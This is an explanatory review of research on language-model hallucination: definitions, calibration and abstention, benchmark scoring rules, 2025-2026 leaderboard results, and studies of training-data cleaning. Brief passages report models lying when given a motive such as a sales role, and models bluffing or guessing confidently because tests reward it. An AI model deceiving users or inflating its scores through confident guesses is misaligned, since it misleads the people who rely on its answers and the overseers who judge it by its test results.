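# Can data cleaning and fine-tuning remove hallucination from language models?

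## What hallucination is and where it enters training

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words of existing text, and its sentences are fluent whether or not they are true. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term came from machine translation, where engineers used it for output that read well in the target language but did not reflect the source sentence (Brunello, *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, 2026).

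In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. ChatGPT said the letters could mean different things in different contexts, but called its invented answer one of the most common meanings.

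The words "presents as fact" matter in the definition. Annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, did not count cautious answers as hallucinations. "Unsupported" is harder to define. A model's idea for a research paper has no fact to check it against, and many researchers would not call it a hallucination. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) still counted all unverifiable content as hallucination in their survey of the field, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, to keep the standard workable, but conceded that the matter is complex.

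### Falsehood, unfaithfulness and deception

A *factuality* hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon. A *faithfulness* hallucination departs from the text or instructions that the user supplied. In one of Brunello's examples, the model receives a passage that gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 feet), and it answers 1,083 metres. Zhang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned, so the text didn't support the answer even if it happened to be true.

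The two faults can occur separately. A faithful summary of a false document repeats the falsehood, and a model trained on flawless data could still mistake feet for metres. Cleaning the data mainly addresses false statements about the world.

Much of the literature describes hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but does not use the terms consistently. Brunello calls a hallucination extrinsic if the supplied text neither supports nor contradicts it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded the 2026 article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality.

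*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, so a false statement alone is not deception. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines separate probabilities for hallucination and lying. Let P(truth) be the total probability that a model gives to all the correct answers to a simple factual question. The probability of hallucination is then 1 − P(truth). The probability of lying is 1 − P(truth | lying intent), where the model has been given a reason to mislead, for instance by being cast as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. If a model answers correctly when asked plainly but falsely in the sales role, the false answer is not due to missing knowledge.

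Some researchers define deception without reference to intention, because nobody has settled whether models have intentions. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as misrepresentation that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. Under such a definition, deception is harder to distinguish from hallucination. *AI Deception* (2025) gives the example of a model whose indifference to truth makes its output more engaging, which increases usage and so influences which model a company deploys. The survey still recommends different remedies for the two problems: calibration and better data for hallucination, and adversarial testing, causal analysis and governance for deception.

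### The stages of training

Developers build a model in stages, and errors can enter at each one.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast collection of text. The result is the *base model*. By Brunello's figures, the collections behind common small open models contain about 2 to 15 trillion tokens. Wikipedia has about 6 billion, roughly 0.3% of the smallest of these collections. Most of the rest is web text that nobody can check line by line. The model stores the facts it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These facts are its *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to facts that it finds in the prompt or through a search. Errors enter as falsehoods copied from the text, facts that have gone out of date, and gaps that the model fills with a plausible guess. Kalai and colleagues proved that the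 gaps remain even if the collection contains no false sentences.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model is trained to imitate example answers. An example may state a fact that the base model never learned, and imitating it trains the model to make claims that its earlier training doesn't support. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

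*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own answers. People or programs score the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so whether RL increases or reduces hallucination depends on what the score rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a fluent fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. An automatic check that gives credit only for correct answers has a similar effect, because "I don't know" scores nothing and a guess might score something. But RL has also reduced hallucination. Kalai and colleagues credit training on human feedback with removing some of the misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models copy from their data.

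Finally, many models search for documents before they answer. Brunello lists several ways this can go wrong: the retrieved passages may distract the model from the question, or the model may misread a passage or rely on one that is false or outdated.

### Calibration and abstention

A language model computes a probability for every possible continuation, and these probabilities give some measure of its uncertainty even when its wording expresses none. A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated model is correct on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

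Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because differently worded responses such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" can be the same answer. In the Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated, even those with under a billion weights, as long as they answered directly instead of reasoning step by step.

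Nobody explicitly trains base models to be calibrated, but the Apple team offer an explanation of why they are anyway. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It would predict text better if it moved some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. Pretraining rewards that kind of improvement, so few gains this easy should remain afterwards. The argument requires the model to have an implicit estimate of which answer it will give before it starts writing, which is why step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration. One link in the argument is fully proved, while the others rest on weaker theorems and on the experiments.

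A calibrated base model can still hallucinate. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days of the year, then produces one of them in the same tone it would use for Einstein's birthday. It will be wrong 364 times in 365, as its probabilities imply. Calibration provides the information a model would need to withhold an answer when it is likely to be wrong.

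Whether that information survives fine-tuning is less clear. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, but the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), was badly miscalibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, the kind of SFT that teaches a model to follow requests, makes models overconfident whichever dataset developers use. The results may differ because Nakkiran and colleagues grouped free-form answers by meaning, while the label-smoothing paper used multiple-choice questions. Results from one family of models are also not enough to show that SFT is harmless to calibration.

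*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta, also counts caveats and pointing out what makes a question unanswerable, but treats refusals on grounds of safety or policy separately. A model may have reason to abstain even when it isn't ignorant of the subject. In the paper's example, a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, which no amount of medical knowledge can settle without the dog's weight. Other questions in the test rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, ask about events after the model's training, or have no agreed answer.

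Kirichenko and colleagues found that fine-tuning two models from early 2025 for step-by-step reasoning lowered their rate of appropriate abstention by 24% on average. The models often gave a definite final answer even when their reasoning included doubts. The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Training after the base model improved abstention overall, though not on questions with missing details. The last stage, RL with automatically checked answers, reduced abstention.

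A model can also abstain too much. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were asked questions they had previously answered "Unknown", this time without that option. They answered about 66% correctly, where chance would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about a third of the answers. Abstaining on those questions loses correct answers, so error counts need to be reported alongside *coverage*, which is how much correct information a model still gives once abstentions are counted.

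### What "remove" and "fine-tuning" can mean

The claim examined here is that neither cleaning the training data nor fine-tuning the model can remove hallucination. Two words in the claim are vague, and whether it is true depends on how they are defined.

If "remove" means zero errors, a system can achieve this by declining every question it can't answer reliably. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or compute. It never hallucinates, but it is useless for most of what people want from a chatbot. No system can answer every question without error, because some questions, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, have no answer that anyone could find.

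A more modest reading of "remove" is that the model gives fewer wrong answers and as many correct ones as before. It might also mean that the model abstains instead of making errors, even if it loses some correct answers too. Figures in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of its research for general readers, help to separate these readings. They come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for earlier GPT models.

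| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors as the older one. That is not removal in the sense of zero errors, and it narrowly misses the weaker standard of fewer errors at equal coverage, because the newer model's share of correct answers was two percentage points lower. The newer model did well at replacing errors with abstentions, although more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong. Because the table compares two different models, it doesn't show which step of training made the difference.

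"Fine-tuning" has a narrow and a broad sense too. In the narrow sense, it is SFT on curated answers. Curators usually write the same answers for all models, but the questions on which a model should abstain depend on what that model knows. Curators can solve this by testing the base model first and writing examples to fit, which takes more work than "simply fine-tuning" suggests. In the broad sense, fine-tuning includes RL, where the scorer sees the model's own answers and can penalize wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

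The claim that data cleaning and fine-tuning cannot remove hallucination is true, but hardly worth debating, if "fine-tuning" means only supervised fine-tuning and "remove" means that the model answers every question without error or abstention. "Cannot" looks too strong if fine-tuning includes reinforcement learning and abstentions count as success. The cases between these two are more worth debating, especially whether clean data and well-chosen examples can reduce errors without also reducing correct answers.

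Researchers approach it from four positions:

- **Better data will fix it.** Models repeat what they read, and Brunello leans this way in calling unverified web text the major source of hallucination, though the same chapter lists many others.
- **It is inevitable.** Xu and colleagues (2024), in a proof that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises, showed that no language model can match the truth on every possible input.
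- **It is a matter of incentives.** Kalai and colleagues argue that models go on guessing because the tests by which developers choose between them reward guesses and give nothing for an honest "I don't know".
- **It needs several methods at once.** Errors enter at every stage, so remedies have to as well, which is how Zhang and colleagues arrange them, from pretraining through SFT and RL to the moment of answering.

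The second and third positions conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, so they count "I don't know" as a failure whenever a true answer exists. Kalai and colleagues count the same reply as a success. Someone could accept both results and conclude that no model will answer everything correctly, but that a model which rarely states a falsehood with confidence is still possible.

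## Measuring hallucination without rewarding guesses

Any measurement of whether data cleaning or fine-tuning has reduced hallucination depends heavily on how the test scores "I don't know". Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models even if their answers stay the same.

### What each measure counts

Suppose two models each take a test of 1,000 factual questions. Model A gets 500 right and 450 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 450 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 500.

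| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 45% | 5% |
| Wrong answers out of answers given | 47% | 10% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 9% |
| Average score with one point lost per error | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A scores better on accuracy but worse on every other measure. Accuracy gives zero for both false answers and abstentions, so A's 400 additional errors don't lower its score, while its 50 additional right answers put it ahead.

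The percentage of all questions that a model answers wrongly most directly measures how many falsehoods a user would see. The percentage of the model's answers that are wrong measures how far to trust an answer it gives. A model that answers one easy question and declines the other 999 does almost perfectly on both measures, so neither is very informative without the percentage of questions answered.

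The fourth measure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models from many developers. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. A model with 950 right answers, 50 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 100%, although it gets only 5% of the questions wrong. The rate can also rise without any new errors. A model with 790 right answers, 120 wrong ones and 90 abstentions has a rate of 57%. If it then answers ten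 of those 90 questions correctly, the rate rises to 60%, because the same 120 errors are divided by 200 questions instead of 210.

A model that can answer few questions correctly can also get a low hallucination rate by declining most of them. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. On an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%. Models of that size can store comparatively few facts, so their low rates are probably due to abstention.

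Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a *net score*, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and counts abstentions as zero. It is the last row of the table multiplied by 100, so A would score 5 and B 40.

None of these measures suits a biography or a report, where one answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. For long texts, many researchers use FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. It splits a text into single claims, checks each one against a reference such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the reference supports. A biography with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, scores 80%.

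A refusal contains no claims, so its FActScore would be zero divided by zero, and the evaluator has to choose a value. If the evaluator gives refusals full marks because they contain nothing unsupported, a model could reach 100% by refusing every request. Leaving refusals out of the average prevents this, but it favours a model that writes only about famous people over one that attempts everybody on the list. A model can also raise its score by writing less, since two correct sentences score higher than a full page with three mistakes. Evaluators therefore have to report the number of supported claims and the share of requests answered alongside the score.

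### When a guess pays

The incentive to guess follows from a short calculation. Let a right answer earn one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer lose L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L / (1 + L).

| Points lost per error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
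|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row is plain accuracy, which has no penalty for wrong answers, so the threshold is zero and any guess that might be right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that if a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one of them has some chance of being right.

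If a model has no way of knowing the birthdays of 1,000 people and guesses a date for each, it would get about 3 right and 997 wrong on average. Its accuracy would still be higher than that of a model that abstains every time. If each wrong answer loses one point, the guessing model averages about −0.99 points per question and the abstaining model scores zero.

The formula also explains how the two models in the worked example compare. A gave 450 more answers than B, with 50 more right and 400 more wrong, so only one in nine of the additional answers was right. Giving them raises A's score above B's only if the penalty for an error is less than an eighth of a point. At exactly an eighth, the two models score the same, and at any higher penalty B scores higher.

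An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for a blank. If a blank earns 0.75 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right, the same threshold as with a three-point penalty for a wrong answer.

No single penalty is right for all uses. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They consider the one-point penalty better than none, but say its 50% threshold will be too lax for some questions and too strict for others. A penalty also works only if the model's confidence helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with 60% confidence in every answer would answer every question at L = 1 and none at L = 3.

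### How popular tests score uncertainty

In the *Nature* article that contains this proof and the theorems about error-free training data, Kalai and colleagues examined the tests that developers cite most. They looked at the ten tests used in mid-2025 by four prominent leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. For each test, they checked whether a model could earn any credit by admitting uncertainty.

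Only one benchmark, WildBench, gave any credit for answering "I don't know", and it gave little. It uses a language model to score replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Its marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply with made-up facts.

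The other nine gave no such credit. SWE-bench, for example, asks models to fix problems reported in real software projects, and it scores a faulty fix the same as a statement that the model could not find one. Some tests use language models to mark mathematical answers, and these markers sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, which also rewards bluffing.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, comes closest to measuring hallucination. Besides accuracy, it reports a calibration error for the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error cannot replace a hallucination rate, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a perfect error of zero, while one that answers every question correctly with the same stated confidence has the worst possible error.

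Ten tests are a small sample, and the researchers picked them for their influence. The HELM project, for instance, has many other tests, including one on social bias where "I don't know" is often the right answer. But the argument is about influential tests. Suppose a method halves a model's errors but lowers its accuracy by two points. The model would do better on a separate hallucination test but worse on most of the tests whose scores the developer advertises. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests will do little unless the main tests change too.

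At least one prominent ranking has moved in that direction. Artificial Analysis' current Intelligence Index combines nine tests into one score and gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight, split between accuracy (10%) and one minus the hallucination rate (5%). Under those weights, model A from the worked example would earn 5.5 of the 15 points and model B about 9. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon's gains came partly from fewer hallucinations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The change is only partial, because HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam with 10% of the weight, counts only right answers.

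### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose changing existing tests instead of adding new ones. With an *open rubric*, each question states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. People who sit exams usually have this information. On an ordinary test, a model has to assume a scoring rule, and if it assumes the wrong one, its results suggest that it guesses too readily or lacks knowledge.

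To see what difference this makes, the researchers tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA in February 2026. One question is about the years in which Santa Anna was vice president.

Each model took the test with and without a consistency check. With the check, the model wrote two answers independently and then judged whether they agreed. It submitted the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The idea is that a model's answers tend to stay the same when it has learned a fact and to vary when it is making one up.

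The table gives average scores without and with the check. For the last two columns of scores, but not the first two, the researchers stated in the questions how they would mark the answers.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
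| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's plain accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42, and a developer who looked only at that number would have dropped the method. The second column gives the score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05, so it was wrong on about 44% of questions. With the check, it was wrong on about 14%. For every 100 questions, the check resulted in 7 fewer right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile wherever the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point.

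When the questions stated the rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Kalai and colleagues infer that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods, while scoring on accuracy alone discourages them from doing so.

The results show the benefit of penalizing errors more clearly than the benefit of telling the model about the penalty. The check raised every model's score even when the questions didn't mention the one-point penalty, and GPT-5 gained more this way than under the open rubric. A developer could get most of the benefit by scoring the old test differently. The check was different at L = 0, where errors carry no penalty and abstaining is pointless, so the model submitted the better of its two answers instead. The gains of one or two points in that column come from having two attempts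 and are not evidence about abstention.

Stating the rule does have a separate advantage, which is that accuracy better reflects how many questions a model can answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 0.37 when the questions gave no rule and 0.46 when they included an instruction to make its best guess, because without a rule it withheld answers that would have earned points.

The same thing happened when the researchers reran OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini with the more cautious GPT-5-mini. On the ordinary test, GPT-5-mini again made far fewer errors but had lower accuracy, 16.0% against 20.6%. When the questions included an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8% against 20.2%. It answered about 62 more questions in every 100 than before and got about 6 more right. Roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

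At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check; a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough, so telling a model the penalty for an error does not make it judge its own reliability accurately.

The check cannot catch an error that the model makes twice, which is presumably why GPT-5 with the check was still wrong on about a quarter of the answers it gave. It also requires three calls to the model for each question. The researchers ran the models at default settings and did not equalise cost, so the table does not reliably show which company's model is best.

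Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users, such as someone asking about a drug dose, rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model that behaves well under a stated rule might still guess without one. A test with hidden but sensible penalties could measure whether the model infers the stakes, although somebody would have to decide how harmful each error is. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also has no category for "I think it was 1837, but check", which may be the most useful reply in practice. Three of the four researchers work or used to work at OpenAI, which sells some of the models tested, but they have published the code, so anyone can repeat the experiment.

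### Where models stood in late 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first, which Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed to a low hallucination rate, whereas the OpenAI and xAI models near the top relied on higher accuracy.

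The company replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000, on 42 topics ranging from law and health to software engineering. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so an easier test does not explain the high scores that followed.

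The next table combines the company's current leaderboard with figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on October 28. Figures marked with an asterisk are approximate and were calculated from the published ones.

| Model (effort setting) | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12%* | 9%* | 57%* | 67 |
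| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5%* | 37%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65%* | 17%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2%* | 50%* | 4% | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are a real example of models A and B. Opus answers more questions correctly, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers, so Carbon has the better net score. With the same answers, Opus would score higher only if the penalty for each error were less than about half a point.

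Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate of the four models but also the best net score. It leaves few questions unanswered or wrong, and wrong guesses make up a large share of those few. If its answers stayed the same, it would remain ahead of Carbon until the penalty for an error reached nearly three points. On these figures, Fable is the better source of facts for someone who can check the answers, but Carbon may be better for someone who can't and for whom a false answer would be harmful.

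Published hallucination rates for Carbon appear to conflict. The October figure is 11%, but Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported 4.2% two weeks later. Both figures refer to version 1.1 of the test. The difference most likely comes from the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The 11% is for Carbon at high effort, and the current leaderboard lists Carbon at medium effort with a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. Voss also describes the 4.2% as a rate "on factual questions", but it is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly. Voss puts Carbon among the models that get at least 45% of the questions right, so its wrong answers make up at most 2.3% of all questions.

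If that explanation is right, one model's hallucination rate nearly triples when a user changes a setting. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing the model, the setting, the version of the test and the corresponding accuracy.

A model can therefore answer a substantial share of questions with few errors, at least when the questions are short and have a single answer. Carbon answered more than half the questions correctly and about one in twenty incorrectly, on a set from which the company had removed the easy questions. However, the scores compare finished products, so they can't be used to separate the effects of data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

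### Invented references and other fading weaknesses

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study, attracted attention in November 2026 for reportedly finding that the newest models almost never invent references. Its actual conclusion is similar but narrower.

The researchers retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to see how the effect changed with the model's release date. They called a finding *expired* if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026.

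The finding about references dates from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. Of the citations by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55% were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these two rarely invented a citation, although some other models still did. The finding counts as expired, but it would also count if the rate had fallen only to 11%, a fifth of the original.

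Some summaries went further than the study. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, wrote that most claims about language models fail within a few months of publication. Queen and Zou classify 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened, and give the period as 15 months.

Other kinds of hallucination have been more persistent. Newer models invent software package names and make errors in niche subjects less often, but they still do both. A literature review on a popular subject is a relatively easy case, and results from it may not carry over to reviews on obscure subjects.

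A lower hallucination rate per answer also doesn't guarantee fewer fabrications in circulation. Voss cites a public tracker that listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. More lawyers using AI, older models still in use and closer scrutiny by courts could all raise that number even as models improve.

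## Cleaning the training data

If a model repeats falsehoods from its training data, the obvious remedy is to take them out. The procedure is much the same for any dataset:

1. Score every training example for how much of its content is false or unsupported.
2. Rank the examples by score and choose a cut-off.
3. Drop the examples beyond the cut-off, trim the offending sentences, or correct them.
4. Train a new model on the result.
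5. Compare it with a model trained on the original data, and with one trained after removing the same amount of data at random.

Researchers often don't compare their method with removing data at random. Removing data can change a model in ways unrelated to truth, such as by making its answers longer or shorter, so without this comparison it is hard to tell whether the scoring achieved anything.

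### Datasets in which a source shows the error

The best evidence that cleaning helps is several years old and comes from systems with one narrow job, such as turning a table into a sentence, an article into a summary or a picture into a description. Each training example pairs a source with a text that somebody wrote from it. A simple program can compare the two and often find names or dates that appear only in the text.

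A model trained on summaries that add information missing from the source can learn to make similar additions, but it cannot learn where the information came from. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) describes a collection of medical abstracts paired with plain-language summaries. Some of the summaries include a sentence on how recent the evidence is, with a date that is not in the abstract. Models trained on these pairs added the same kind of sentence with the wrong date.

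*Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports the most impressive result in this literature, a 97% reduction in errors after cleaning a dataset about restaurants. Each example in the dataset pairs a short list of attributes, such as name, price range and area, with sentences that crowd workers wrote from it. In up to 40% of the examples, the sentences left out something on the list or added something that wasn't there. The researchers kept the sentences and corrected the lists to match, using a script that searched for known phrases. In a sample of 200 examples, the script made mistakes in about a fifth.

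The researchers then retrained TGen and counted omissions, additions and wrong values as a share of all attributes. TGen's error rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, while that of a second, weaker system fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%. Nearly all of TGen's original errors were omissions. Invented details affected only 0.14% of attributes before the cleaning and 0.10% after it. When the researchers cleaned only the additions, TGen's total error rate was still 3.09%, but when they cleaned only the omissions, it fell to 0.53%. The experiment is good evidence that clean pairs make a system more faithful to its source, but it provides little evidence about hallucination.

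Invention is a much bigger problem in WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. An earlier study had found that 62% of the sentences contain information not in the table. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) first tried deleting all but the 20% of examples whose sentences shared the most words with their tables. On an automatic measure, the retrained model's precision barely changed, from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall, which reflects how much of the expected information its sentences contain, fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Filippova did not test a random 20%, so the drop in recall may simply come from having less data.

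It worked better to keep every example and tag it with one of five levels of unsupported content. At test time, the model always received the cleanest tag. Human raters judged 76% of its sentences faithful to the table, against 51% for the same model without tags. The number of table entries it mentioned fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3 per sentence. A second way of scoring the examples used two models, only one of which was given the table. It counted a word as unsupported if the model with the table failed to predict it and the model without the table gave it a higher probability. With this method, the number of entries mentioned did not fall, and raters judged 66% of sentences faithful. A model can evidently still learn to write from noisy examples if tags distinguish them from clean ones.

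A model's *loss* on a training example measures how badly it predicted the text. *Loss truncation*, which Kang and Hashimoto introduced in 2020, ignores the examples with the highest losses, typically the top fifth, on the assumption that unsupported content is hard to predict. It does not compare the text with its source.

Flores and Cohan tested data cleaning on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, counting a summary as hallucinated if it contained a name, number or date that was not in the article. The hallucination rate was 68.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 58.8% with loss truncation. Deleting sentences with such details from the training summaries lowered it to 32.0%, less than half the rate with ordinary fine-tuning. The study's well-known "26.8%" reduction is the difference in percentage points between loss truncation and deleting the sentences.

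On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-line summaries, the best cleaning method reached only 69.3%, compared with 72.6% for loss truncation and 76.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Trimming a one-line summary means deleting the whole example, and cleaning removed almost half of the 204,045 training examples. Flores and Cohan also started from a model already fine-tuned on XSum, so it may have learned to add unsupported details before the cleaning.

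One study found that loss truncation, which drops training examples with high losses, works poorly at removing unsupported ones. After one pass through the data, unsupported examples had higher losses, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. Most words in a sentence are ordinary, so a single invented name has little effect on the sentence's overall loss. Counting only the losses on names, numbers and dates helped with medical summaries, where the hallucination rate fell from 42.7% to 20.6%, but those summaries also shared much less wording with the human-written ones.

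*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) did include a random comparison. The researchers scored each training example for LLaVA, a model that describes images, by how strongly it would discourage the model from ending its description. Training on very detailed descriptions pushes a model to keep writing after it has mentioned everything it can make out in the picture, and it then starts to invent objects. The table shows the results for 500 test images.

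| Training data removed | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented objects, as a share of objects named | Real objects named | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% | 57.8 |
| Worst 10% | 35.4% | 14.0% | 64.5% | 63.7 |
| Worst 20% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% | 45.5 |
| Worst 30% | 29.4% | 11.7% | 58.0% | 49.2 |
| Random 20% | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% | 68.9 |
| Best 20% | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% | 100.6 |

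Removing the worst 20% of training examples cut the share of descriptions with an invented object by about 24%, while removing examples at random did not improve that measure. However, random removal achieved 2.0 of the 3.2 points of improvement in the share of mentioned objects that were invented. The filtered model also wrote descriptions about a fifth shorter and named fewer of the objects actually present, so some of the gain came from saying less. Many of the deleted examples were accurate but contained more detail than the model could detect.

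### Filtering web text for truth

A web page that gives the wrong date for a battle comes with no source to check it against. A filter has to have the right date stored, look it up, or score the page on something other than accuracy.

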